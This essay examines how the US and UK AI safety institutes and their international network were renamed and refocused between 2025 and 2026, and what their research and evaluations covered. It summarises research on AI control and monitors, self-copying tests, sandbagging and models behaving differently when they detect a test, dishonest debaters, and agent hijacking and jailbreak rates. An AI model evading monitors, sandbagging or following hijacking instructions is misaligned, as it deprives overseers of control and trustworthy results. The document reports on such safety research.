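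Axios (2025) reported that NIST dismissed only 73 probationary employees in the first week of March, about 15% of the number first threatened. Of these, 42 worked in the offices that run the CHIPS Act's subsidies for semiconductor manufacturing, and none of the 73 were technical staff. The institute therefore lost between zero and 31 people in these dismissals, none of them testers.

Neither NIST nor the press appears to have published a count of everyone who left the institute between January and June, or their reasons for leaving. Some may have resigned because of the threat, and a count of dismissals would not include them. The figures rule out a mass dismissal of the institute's scientists in that round, but they don't show how many scientists stayed.

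Axios (2025) noted on 20 February that it was also unclear whether the administration had singled out the institute for its subject or because probationary staff were the easiest to dismiss. The second explanation fits better. The administration was dismissing probationary staff across the government, and the NIST plan would have removed 57% of the CHIPS staff who worked on incentives and 67% of those who worked on research and development. Semiconductor subsidies are unrelated to AI safety, but they were another of Biden's programmes, so politics could still have influenced the choice. NIST also kept its technical staff, which would have been unlikely if the aim had been to remove people who tested models for danger.

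A threat can change what people write even if nobody carries it out. Suppose Ben, the hypothetical evaluator, had joined the institute in October 2024. On 19 February he reads that he will probably lose his job, and he waits twelve days to find out. Meanwhile, he finishes a report on self-copying models and changes a heading from "Loss of control" to "Unauthorised replication", though nobody has asked him to. He keeps his job in March but doesn't change the heading back. The health researchers who reworded their grant applications after 2003 did much the same.

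Jim Secreto, a Commerce official under Biden, told Axios that dismissing nonpartisan technical staff would be a mistake even for an administration that wanted a different policy, because they could help carry it out. Heclo made much the same case for neutral officials fifty years earlier.

### The March agreement with outside partners

In early March NIST sent a revised agreement to members of the AI Safety Institute Consortium, a group of more than 280 organisations that did joint research with the institute. Will Knight reported in WIRED on 14 March that NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members. NIST asked them to prioritise "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness". It also dropped requests for work on discriminatory behaviour by models and on labelling AI-generated content.

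Stella Biderman, who runs EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group that worked with the institute, told WIRED that the changes came from the White House. The wording of the revised agreement supports her claim, because the phrases "human flourishing" and "economic competitiveness" were probably taken from Trump's order of 23 January, which named both as aims of American AI policy.

The agreement was a contract between NIST and outside organisations that described their joint work. It did not set rules for what the institute's staff could say. Commerce's 2008 order on public communications still determined what Ben needed to clear, and a university in the consortium could still publish research on fairness outside the joint work. But the change could affect Ben's research. If a university that had supplied him with tests for racial discrimination switched to tests for political slant, he would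 probably publish more about political slant, even though his opinions and his right to speak had not changed. Whitford (2025) reports in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* that by 11 April the directive on ideological bias had begun to reach government scientists as well as their partners.

It is reasonable to measure political slant. A tester could ask a model for a thousand poems praising Republican politicians and a thousand praising Democrats. If the model refused 300 of the Republican poems and 20 of the Democratic ones, the tester would have found a real defect, which matters in a product that millions of voters use. Defining an unbiased answer to a question about abortion is much harder. The Biden administration had also written its own priorities into the agreement by asking for work on discrimination. But concern about political slant does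 not explain why NIST deleted "AI safety", because a model that helps someone make a pathogen is dangerous whether or not its answers are politically slanted.

Deleting the words did not always end work on the subjects. The consortium kept "safety" in its name for another fourteen months. In May 2026, NIST renamed the consortium, asked members to sign another amendment, and restarted a group on chemical and biological security. NIST also listed a group on "bias effects" and misinformation, run with a research agency of the intelligence services.

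### Lutnick's statement of 3 June

Howard Lutnick, the new commerce secretary, had praised NIST's AI scientists at his confirmation hearing in January. According to *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency* (Meyer, 2025), he wanted a "light-touch" approach to AI, like the US approach to cybersecurity, in which the government helps write standards that companies adopt voluntarily. His announcement that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation was more combative. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) combines a short quotation from him with a list of six tasks for the centre, and uses the word "safety" only in the institute's old name.

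Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", and promised that innovators would no longer face such limits. He gave no example. The institute could not have censored or regulated anyone, because companies took part in its tests voluntarily and could ignore its guidance. The complaint better fits Biden's executive order, which used the Defense Production Act, a national security law, to make developers of the largest models report their safety tests to the government. Lutnick may also have feared that official guidance on misinformation and bias would lead companies to suppress lawful opinions. Voluntary guidance can have that effect on companies that want the government's goodwill, but the complaint was still a poor description of the testers' work.

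The department also told the centre to examine AI systems made by America's adversaries for "malign foreign influence" and for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a system misbehave under certain conditions. The task makes sense because an American company that uses a Chinese model usually cannot check how the developer trained it. Many methods for finding covert behaviour in a Chinese model would also work on an American one, so the task could sustain some research relevant to loss of control. But the department mentioned covert behaviour only in connection with adversaries' systems.

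The centre also had to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". This put a testing body on one side of a policy argument. If Ben published his result that an American model completed seven of ten self-copying tasks, a European regulator could cite it to support a rule that Ben's centre might have to oppose. His managers would have a reason to prefer bland wording or a long delay. The department could answer that it has always promoted American industry and that the centre need not oppose rules it thinks necessary, but the same managers would still have to judge both how dangerous the model is and whether the regulation is necessary.

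The institute's strategic vision of May 2024 is the earlier text most comparable to Lutnick's statement, because both set out the institute's general purpose.

| Subject | Vision, May 2024 | Statement, June 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of advanced models | For potential and emerging risks | For "demonstrable" national security risks | Kept, with narrower wording |
| Guidance for developers | On evaluating and reducing risks | On measuring and improving security | Kept, with security in place of safety |
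| Science of AI safety | Basis of the mission | Not mentioned | Dropped |
| Civil society groups | Named as partners | Not mentioned | Dropped |
| Work with other countries | Cooperation on AI safety | Opposition to burdensome rules, and US dominance of standards | Replaced |
| Adversaries' AI systems | No separate task | Tests for backdoors and foreign influence | Added |

A week later, NIST described the change to its outside advisory committee in much calmer terms. It said on a slide that the centre would be industry's main contact in government and would remain part of NIST, but left out the censorship charge and foreign regulation. The omissions could mean that NIST's managers disliked Lutnick's language, but a slide has little room and this one linked to his full statement.

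### Whether the work changed

Early trade press coverage stressed continuity. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* predicted that the centre would keep testing models and writing guidance, and MeriTalk reported that Lutnick had indicated he would not abandon safety concerns. Kelly's testers had already concentrated on national security, so the priorities Lutnick named were familiar to them. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that the 2024 testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic were still running, on updated terms.

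The idea of removing "safety" from the name came partly from Congress. Some lawmakers had already backed a new name in bipartisan legislation, and earlier in February Representative Jay Obernolte had said he would reintroduce a bill to call the institute the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability. These lawmakers may have thought a less contentious name would help the institute survive. If so, the change could even have protected the testers' work.

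Critics thought the institute's purpose had changed. Carvao (2025) called the renaming a pivot between "two competing visions", from one concerned with long-term risk and public accountability to one concerned with speed and competition. Oduro (2025), in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable*, objected that a body meant to work with universities and civil society had become industry's contact point. Her account shows that part of this change came under Biden, when NIST turned its proposed consortium working group on society and technology into one on safety and security, despite her request that every group consider concerns such as bias.

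The two accounts are compatible because they concern different parts of the institute's job. An evaluator who tested models for help with biological weapons in 2024 could probably have kept the same test and computer in July 2025. Someone who arranged joint projects with civil rights groups, or cooperation with foreign institutes, would have had to find a new purpose for the work. The renegotiated agreements leave some doubt about whether even the testing stayed the same. Edwards (2026) reports in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that NIST said it had brought the agreements into line with Lutnick's directives, and a new clause about which risks to test could change the testing considerably without the public knowing.

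### Whether "demonstrable" excludes forecasts

The department told the centre to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It is more sensible to read this as requiring that testers can demonstrate a dangerous capability in an existing system than as banning the study of anything that has not yet happened. Biosecurity is one of the department's own examples, and the centre could do almost no work on it if a terrorist first had to kill people with an AI-designed pathogen. In the previous sentence, the department also asked for evaluations of capabilities that "may pose risks", which includes future risks. "Such as" also leaves room for risks the department did not list.

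Suppose Ben tests three models released a year apart, and they complete two, four and seven of ten self-copying tasks. The scores and the rise from two to seven are plainly demonstrable. If he adds that next year's model will probably complete nine, he is forecasting what a system nobody has built will do, but the forecast is short-range and he can soon check it. A manager could reasonably allow it or cut it. The manager would almost certainly cut Ben's view that loss of control is more likely than not within twenty years, because no test of today's models can demonstrate it.

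The phrase therefore excludes some forecasts, mainly long-range ones, though it probably removed little that the institute was about to publish. Kelly's testers had also spent their time on existing models. The phrase may have affected planning more. Under the 2024 wording, Ben could have justified studying an ability that no model yet had by calling it an emerging risk, but in 2025 he would have needed a preliminary result first.

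The administration had a respectable reason for preferring demonstrations. A sceptical company can repeat Ben's ten tasks and see whether it also gets seven, but it cannot repeat his twenty-year forecast. NIST's influence depends on measurements that people of any party will accept, and expert estimates of catastrophe differ too widely for that. Some of the scientists who reportedly objected to Christiano's appointment in 2024 might have welcomed the new phrase for the same reason. But governments need time to prepare. If AI developers release a dangerous model a few months after its abilities become measurable, a centre that waits for a demonstration can give ministers and companies only that much warning.

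## The UK institute after its renaming, February 2025 to June 2026

Peter Kyle removed "safety" from the British institute's name nearly four months before Howard Lutnick did the same in Washington. Both men put national security first, but in the speech announcing the new name Kyle also warned of losing control of AI, a risk Lutnick did not mention. Kyle promised that the institute's work would not change, and outsiders can partly check this against what its staff have published since.

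### The announcement of 14 February 2025

Kyle spoke at the Munich Security Conference three days after JD Vance's speech in Paris. He opened by rejecting "the doomsayers and the pessimists", but then reported alarming results from the institute's tests. In 2024, AI models had for the first time performed at PhD level on sets of chemistry and biology questions. Testers had also found ways round the safeguards of every model they examined. Kyle thought it "almost certain" that the dangerous abilities would keep improving. He also discussed artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system that matches people at most mental tasks. He said that losing control of it would be catastrophic and "must be avoided at all costs".

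Kyle was describing the severity of loss of control, not its likelihood. Anna could have cited the speech when asking for clearance, as she could have cited the founding document in 2023. But Kyle had just rejected doomsayers, and he might have counted her 20% estimate as doomsaying.

Kyle also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether or not the public can download them. He said that the government could not discuss the results publicly but would share them with allies. Secrecy has an obvious purpose, since a published list of a model's weaknesses helps attackers. But a minister had now announced in advance that the public would not see the results of a whole class of tests. Either staff did not treat this as an absolute ban or it did not last, because the AI Security Institute later published a comparison of hacking abilities in which DeepSeek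 V4-Pro and another freely available model matched closed models four to seven months older.

The institute also got a new criminal misuse team, which works with the Home Office, the interior ministry, on crimes such as fraud and the making of child sexual abuse images. The institute's *Our Research Agenda*, undated but evidently from 2025, describes a test for criminal misuse. Staff wrote requests for help with crimes, such as how to embezzle money without alerting auditors, reworded them many times and sent them to various models. Another AI model then graded each answer as a refusal, insubstantial help or substantial help. The test measures how readily a model helps with crimes, but not whether its advice would work.

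Kyle described the change to Parliament ten days later in two slightly different ways. In a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the institute "will not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech", almost the same wording as in the department's press release. But in *AI Security Institute*, his written statement of the same day, Kyle (2025) said that the new name reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on", and that its work "doesn't centre on" those subjects. In the letter he was setting a limit on future work, while in the statement he was describing what he took to be the existing position. Kyle had changed very little unless the institute had worked on bias before, in which case he was ending a line of research.

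DSIT's press release caused further confusion. It quoted Kyle's promise that the work "won't change", but its examples of serious risks were weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and it did not mention AI escaping human control. Meyer concluded in Fortune that the institute no longer appeared to focus on AI "running amok". His article was first published just after midnight London time, and Kyle's speech later that day proved this reading wrong.

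### The dispute over bias

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body that studies AI's effects on society, was "deeply concerned" that the government had cut bias out of the institute's scope. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, he pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and the UK, and warned that the public might turn against AI if the government did nothing about such harms. His warning used Kyle's own reasoning against him, since Kyle had defended the institute partly by arguing that businesses only use technology they trust. Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a fact-checking organisation, feared that the government would leave decisions about training data to the most powerful internet platforms.

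Birtwistle also thought it unclear whether anyone else would now deal with bias. Kyle wrote to Onwurah that his department would do so through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing discrimination, and through work on AI assurance, meaning checks that organisations adopt AI responsibly. Neither programme, as Kyle described it, tests unreleased models, which the institute can do because companies give it access. The institute could still tell a developer before release that its model helps people make pathogens, but not that the model marks down job applications from women.

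This division of labour has a reasonable defence. In the founding document, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology argued that only governments can test for national security dangers, because the tests require very sensitive knowledge. A university could test for bias without such knowledge. For example, it could send a released model 1,000 pairs of job applications, identical except that one has a man's name and the other a woman's, and count how often the model prefers the man.

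Kyle's other argument, that the institute's staff are scientists and should not decide what counts as bias, is weaker. If the model prefers the man in 560 of the 1,000 pairs, scientists can count that, but whether it is acceptable is a political decision. Weapons research involves the same division. Anna's colleagues can measure how much a chatbot helps a novice make a toxin, but someone else has to decide how much help is too much, and Kyle did not conclude that the institute should therefore stop studying toxins.

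Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, took the same line as Kyle's written statement, saying in the department's release that the focus "from the start has been on security". He was right about the emphasis, since the 2023 summit had also concentrated on misuse and loss of control, but bias was in scope too. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* gave a way to check training data for bias as its example of a technical tool the institute might provide. Sunak had promised research on "all the risks", from social harms such as bias to the most extreme. The institute had also invited grant applications on bias four months before the renaming.

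Meyer thought that Britain was aligning itself with Trump. In the same week, the UK had joined the US in refusing to sign the Paris declaration. Kyle's mention of freedom of speech also fits this explanation. The institute's founding list of test priorities did not include freedom of speech, so he was ruling out something it had not set out to do, unless he meant its work on disinformation. His remark makes more sense as a reassurance to people who suspected safety bodies of censorship, a complaint that Lutnick made openly in June. But this evidence is circumstantial, and Kyle gave a different reason for the new name, that it matched what most people would expect of such an institute.

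### Four documents compared

The table compares the founding document with three later texts. The four documents differ in purpose and length, and the comparison is not a statistical study of everything the institute has written. The last column covers the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

| Risk | Founding document, November 2023 | Kyle's letter, February 2025 | Research agenda, 2025 | Trends report, December 2025 |
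|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | Planned tests and tools | Excluded | Not among the six risk areas | No section |
| Misinformation | Planned tests | Not mentioned | Covered in part, through AI-generated content and deception | Survey and experiments |
| Crime | Cybercrime | New team, with fraud and child sexual abuse as examples | One of the six risk areas | No section |
| Cyberattacks | Planned tests | Named as a focus | One of the six risk areas | Test results |
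| Chemical and biological misuse | Planned tests | Named as a focus | One of the six risk areas, with details withheld | Test results |
| Loss of control | Planned tests | Risks "from the models themselves" | One of the six risk areas, plus research on control and alignment | Test results |

Bias is the only risk listed in 2023 that is missing from all three later texts. Loss of control appears in every column. Kyle's letter omits misinformation, but the two documents that the institute's staff wrote afterwards include it, so staff could still work on at least one subject that the minister had not listed.

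A topic's absence from one document proves little, as the row on crime shows. Kyle had made crime a priority, yet the trends report ten months later has no section on it. The new team may have had no results ready, or it may have held back results that criminals could use. The missing section on bias would be equally weak evidence if Kyle had not excluded the subject in writing.

The research agenda doesn't reflect scientific judgement alone either. It acknowledges that government priorities have influenced the programme, and that some research objectives can't be published because the work is sensitive.

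### Research on loss of control

The agenda has three strands of research on loss of control. One team studies *autonomous systems*, testing whether models have abilities that would let them escape oversight. Another works on *control*, or limiting the damage an AI system can do even if its goals differ from its developers', for instance by having a second model monitor it. A third works on *alignment*, or giving a system the goals its developers intend.

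Much of this research is for systems that nobody has built. The control team wants methods that will still work on AGI and superintelligence. It builds copies of the software environments inside AI companies and tests whether a model can steal secrets there or sabotage safety research without a monitor detecting it. Ben would have found such work harder to justify under the US centre's 2025 remit.

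The alignment team's first aim is honesty, because a dishonest system could hide what its overseers need to know. One of the team's methods is *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving, now at the institute, proposed with colleagues in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question that is too hard for a person to settle unaided. The person judges the arguments, and developers reward the winner in training. The method depends on honest arguments tending to win, but a dishonest system can quickly produce an argument so tangled that an honest system would need exponentially longer to find the flaw. The team hopes to solve this problem and then prove that a system will be honest if its training has run to completion.

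The trends report includes the autonomous systems team's tests of whether models can copy themselves. Each test covers one step of the process, such as passing a bank's identity checks, renting computing power, or installing a copy of the model there. On a set of 11 tests, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models had exceeded 60%. They did better at getting money and computing power than at copying themselves and keeping the copy running. The tests are simplified, and the institute's staff thought current models would probably fail to copy themselves in real conditions.

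The institute gave reassuring results as much prominence as worrying ones. Models can *sandbag*, or deliberately do badly in tests, if someone instructs them to. The institute searched more than 2,700 records of past tests for models that reasoned about sandbagging without being told to. It found none, although a few models detected that they were in a test and behaved differently. Staff warned that the search could have missed some sandbagging. They also had no evidence of any model spontaneously trying to copy itself.

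The AI Security Institute also funded outside researchers through the Alignment Project, its grant programme. The institute said that by February 2026 new partners had brought the project's total funding to £27 million. This is well above the US centre's annual budget of $10 million, though the total apparently includes partners' contributions and may cover several years. In May 2026 the institute published a report on how well people can oversee today's AI systems and how that oversight could weaken as the systems improve. If ministers had wanted to steer the institute away from loss of control, they probably would not have let it pay outsiders to study the problem.

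### Research on persuasion and other social effects

Meyer's report that the institute was "no longer keeping an eye on societal risks" also turned out to be wrong. The agenda has a section on how AI could manipulate people and another on *societal resilience*, which covers risks from the wide use of AI, such as market instability and changes to employment. The section on societal resilience was new in 2025. In May 2026 the institute made the topic part of a research partnership with Microsoft.

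The institute's largest social study was about political persuasion, a subject close to freedom of speech. The study, published in *Science*, had more than 76,000 participants. Researchers measured people's views on political issues before and after they talked to a chatbot. Larger models were more persuasive, but extra training for persuasion made more difference than size. Some of the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) listed the study among the institute's achievements.

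Other results were less worrying. In a survey of nearly 2,500 British voters, 32% of chatbot users had used one to research election topics in the week before the 2024 general election, equivalent to 13% of eligible voters. In an experiment, the institute found that chatbots and ordinary internet searches were nearly equal in how much they increased belief in true information and reduced belief in false information. The staff noted that other studies had less reassuring results.

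The institute also surveyed 2,028 people and found that a third had used AI for emotional support or companionship in the past year, and 4% did so every day. When an AI companion service went down, posts in an online forum for its users rose to more than 30 times the usual rate, and many described anxiety or trouble sleeping.

Kyle's exclusion seems to have covered bias and discrimination but not social effects in general. Some of the institute's research on social effects could have begun before the renaming and been published afterwards, such as the election survey, which asked about July 2024. But the institute tracked how much freedom new financial tools gave AI systems until July 2025, five months after Kyle's speech, and it started its societal resilience programme that year.

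The boundary between research on manipulation and research on bias is not sharp. One study in the agenda uses a game in which players try to work out whether someone is lying. The aim was to learn whether AI deceives some groups of people more easily than others. Suppose a researcher finds that a chatbot deceives pensioners twice as often as students. She could publish that as research on manipulation. If she found that the same chatbot gave pensioners worse job advice, a cautious manager might decide that this was research on bias and tell her to stop.

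### Whether the remit and staff changed

In December 2025 Adam Beaumont, then interim director, wrote that the institute had "shifted to a clearer, more focused remit, reflected in our new name". That is hard to reconcile with Kyle's claim that the new name matched priorities the team had always had. It fits better with Kyle's promise that the work would not change, because the institute could have lost a subject from its remit while most of its teams carried on as before.

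Beaumont's word is useful because he ran the institute, but he had joined only a few months earlier, after the renaming. An end-of-year list of achievements is also unlikely to be a careful history. The safest conclusion from these texts is that the remit narrowed while research on extreme risk continued and probably grew. It is unclear how much bias research the institute lost, because much of the bias research in the founding documents was only planned.

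The staff also grew. The AI Safety Institute had aimed for 50 to 60 technical researchers by the end of 2024, and the renamed institute has more than 100 technical staff. These totals do not show how many people work on each risk, so the institute could have grown mainly by hiring cyber specialists, as Beaumont's background at GCHQ might suggest.

Some senior researchers stayed through the change. The *AISI Frontier AI Trends Report* (D'Cruz, Pearson and colleagues, 2025) lists Christopher Summerfield, who was head of societal impacts research before the renaming, as an author, along with Irving and Jade Leung. The institute is therefore unlikely to have replaced its societal impacts and alignment researchers wholesale. The author list doesn't show who left, or whether those who stayed had to drop projects they cared about.

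### What named staff said about extreme risk

The New York Times article that The Indian Express ran in May 2026 includes remarks by four people at the institute. Leung, its chief technology officer and an adviser to Keir Starmer, said she lost sleep over how slowly governments respond compared with the speed of the technology. Beaumont said AI's mimicry of human behaviour was a major fear. Xander Davies, who leads the team that attacks models' safeguards, spoke about stopping chatbots from answering dangerous questions. Hogarth said that he believed in "getting the technology right" and that government had a role in it.

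In the article, none of the four gave a probability of catastrophe or called for a pause. Leung, Beaumont and Davies presumably needed authorisation to speak to a newspaper, so one would expect this restraint whether they privately put the probability at 2% or 50%. The journalist may also have left out remarks of this kind.

Hogarth's statements offer the clearest comparison over time, although he is the chair rather than an ordinary member of staff. In his 2023 essay he warned that AI could destroy the human race. In February 2025 he spoke of "serious risks to the public", and in 2026 of getting the technology right. The official language around him was already cautious at the founding in November 2023, so the later statements are not good evidence that he gradually became less afraid. He also sold his stake in Anthropic after he joined, to avoid a conflict of interest, and called that choice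 "expensive".

Sacrifices can be better evidence of people's beliefs than approved quotations. Hogarth gave up a stake in a company that was worth about $4 billion in early 2023 and might soon be worth $900 billion, and many researchers turned down better-paid jobs. They very probably think the work matters. But their sacrifices do not show what they think about loss of control, since someone could accept a lower salary to prevent cyberattacks while thinking it is a fantasy.

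The staff were blunter in their technical writing. The alignment section of the research agenda begins with the claim that nobody knows a reliable way to stop a sufficiently capable AI system from getting round its safeguards and causing harm. In the trends report, D'Cruz and colleagues warned of "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control" as a worst case and added that "many experts" take the possibility seriously. In the founding document, the same worry was attributed to "some experts". The change in wording is too small to show much, but it does not suggest that the renamed institute had become less willing to mention the danger.

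The disclaimers in the trends report concern what the tests can show. The report says that it "should not be read as a forecast", that success in a simplified task may not carry over to the real world, and that it could be underestimating what models can do. It still considers it plausible that the trend will lead to AGI in the coming years. It therefore discusses how severe loss of control could be and how quickly the relevant abilities are improving, but does not estimate how likely it is. Scientists under no political pressure might also have left out an estimate, because the tests cannot supply one, but a manager worried about headlines would have wanted it left out too.

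### The renaming of the international network

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes soon dropped "safety" from its name too. Its ten founding members, in November 2024, were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. Members had discussed an earlier proposal for a new name at a meeting in Canada in 2025, after the British and American renamings. Some objected and the proposal failed, according to the head of the South Korean institute (Yoo, 2025, *AI safety institutes remain focused despite politics, South Korean official says*). He also said that members had agreed to keep working together on safety research although their governments' approaches were diverging.

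The network's members confirmed its new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, at a meeting in San Diego in early December 2025. *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name* (Hersey and Yoo, 2025) grouped the change with the national renamings. The UK became the network's coordinator. The members had apparently settled this by July, when the South Korean official expected Britain to take over the leadership from the US after November.

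Public accounts do not appear to name the member that proposed the change or those that first opposed it. The UK and the US seem the most likely proposers, since the old name no longer fitted either of their institutes, but this is a guess. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the new name to the network's "evolving priorities" and the pace of AI development, but did not explain why the earlier objections were dropped.

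The new name describes the members' work of measuring AI systems, without using the word "safety" or "security". It leaves each government to decide what the measurements are for. That may be why the objectors accepted it. The network's later work fits the description. For example, a meeting in Seoul produced guidance on good testing practice, which the AI Security Institute presented in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*.

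## The US centre from June 2025 to November 2026: evaluations, directors and the end of publication

After the US centre was renamed in June 2025, its most visible work was a series of evaluations of Chinese AI models. The White House, in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, told the centre to test such models for censorship and for agreement with the talking points of the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), and to publish the results "as appropriate". The centre published its first evaluation that September. By November 2026 it had apparently stopped publishing evaluations and had no permanent director, and some of its officials were reportedly answering to the White House.

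### The DeepSeek evaluation

The centre compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic on 19 *benchmarks*, or standard sets of tasks. Some were public, and the centre had built others with universities and federal agencies. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model beat DeepSeek's best, V3.1, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the American model solved over 20% more. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5 mini cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for the same results.

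The centre also tested two kinds of attack. In *agent hijacking*, someone hides malicious instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working for its user, such as an email. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents running on leading American models. In the simulated tests, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords. A *jailbreak* is a prompt written to get round a model's refusals. With a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

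The jailbreak result is more useful because it gives both rates. "12 times more likely" alone could mean rates of 60% and 5%, or of 6% and 0.5%, and a company choosing a model would want to know which.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the evaluation to promote American products. He said it was clear that "American AI dominates", with DeepSeek "trailing far behind", and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". The scores are more mixed than he claimed. The centre listed many of them again in its December 2025 evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. The table gives the percentage of tasks that four of the models solved.

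| Benchmark | GPT-5 (US) | gpt-oss (US) | DeepSeek V3.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking) | 73.5 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 63.0 | 42.6 | 54.8 | 56.2 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 86.9 | 71.2 | 79.3 | 83.8 |
| SMT 2025 (school mathematics) | 91.8 | 82.3 | 86.2 | 93.1 |

DeepSeek V3.1 was far behind GPT-5 at hacking but much closer in mathematics. It also beat gpt-oss on six of the eight benchmarks the centre listed in December. DeepSeek V3.1 and gpt-oss are both *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run. A company that wanted a model on its own computers could reasonably have preferred the Chinese one for its abilities, though the security results were a good reason to hesitate.

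### How the centre scored political content

According to the technology news site iHLS, the DeepSeek evaluation included 190 questions about Chinese history and politics, in English and Chinese. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models.

For Kimi K2 Thinking, the centre used a larger set of questions and reported a "CCP alignment score", which CAISI defined as the average percentage of CCP talking points that a model agrees with in its answers. If Ben, the hypothetical evaluator at the centre, asks a model about the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989 and the answer repeats one of the four official talking points on his list, it scores 25%. Ben then averages the scores for all the questions. Kimi K2 Thinking scored about 26% in Chinese and 7% in English, and its scores in Spanish and Arabic were very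 low.

The method is reasonable but has weaknesses. The centre described the score as a measure of censorship, yet a model that refuses to discuss Tiananmen repeats no talking points and would presumably score zero on that question. Some talking points may also be true or at least arguable, so an honest answer could agree with them. Testing GPT-5 on the same questions helps, because its score gives a rough idea of how often a model agrees without the influence of Chinese censors. The score does not measure agreement with American government talking points, so it cannot show whether American models have a similar fault.

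### The evaluations of July 2026

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June. The centre judged the model's overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. The gap between GLM-5.2 and the American models depended heavily on the test. They all scored at least 95% on three sets of school mathematics problems, but on PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview 80.1%. The centre keeps PortBench private, which makes it harder for developers to train their models on the answers but prevents outsiders from repeating the test.

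The comparison of safeguards was less even. The centre tested the American models with their developers' filters switched on, but ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers rather than through Z.ai's online service, which might have extra filters. It acknowledged that tests of the online service could give different results. Its choice makes sense for users who download the model, because they get no filters from Z.ai, but the result is less informative about people who use the online service.

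Some findings favoured the Chinese model. None of the publicly available hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2, and the centre thought it probably resisted such attacks better than other open-weight models. Staff who wanted to flatter American companies would probably have left these findings out. The political influence is much clearer in the choice of models to evaluate. The White House told the centre to look for faults in Chinese models, and Lutnick used the results as advertising. Any government has good reason to check foreign software, but the public learns little about the dangers of the more capable American models from evaluations of Chinese ones.

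The last known evaluation was UK AISI and CAISI's joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published on 23 July. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the main results. The testers gave models 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's software and scored how far each got towards turning them into attacks. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, and the leading American models averaged 76.2%. The American models gained full control of the target in 20 of the 41 cases, and Kimi K3 in none.

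In a second test, a model had to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network with no active defenders, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the attack once in ten attempts. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, noted that the institutes did not name the American models. Outsiders can download Kimi K3 and check its score, but they cannot check the American average. The institutes may have wanted to protect unreleased models or to avoid telling attackers which product was best at hacking.

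### The directors of 2026

Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, lost the directorship in April 2026 after four days. The Associated Press wrote that he was fired, while the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House had asked him to resign. Some officials told the Journal that they linked the decision to the administration's feud with Anthropic. In February the Pentagon had effectively blacklisted the company for refusing to loosen its safeguards on autonomous weapons and surveillance, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. The administration does not appear to have given a public reason for Burns's departure.

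A director who has recently worked for a company that the centre tests has a possible conflict of interest. The usual remedy is to have someone else make decisions about that company. If Burns's old job was the only objection, removing him was a harsh response, and the White House could have found the problem in his CV.

Chris Fall was the next director. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported in April that he was the expected choice. He had worked at the Department of Energy during Trump's first term, so he was less likely to face questions about his loyalty. He confirmed his resignation on 20 July, after three months in the job. The Commerce Department also confirmed it but gave no reason, according to Financial Express.

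Fall may have had little influence while he was there. In June, as Straight Arrow News also reported, the Commerce Department made Anthropic stop foreigners from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company's strongest models. Fall had reportedly been briefed on their abilities, and his staff seem to have tested them days earlier. But Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* described the decision as the result of a struggle among people close to the president, in which the centre's tests seem to have had little effect. The article doesn't establish that this was why Fall left.

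Arvind Raman, the director of NIST and a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, then also became the centre's acting director. He still held both jobs in early November, almost 16 weeks after Fall confirmed his resignation.

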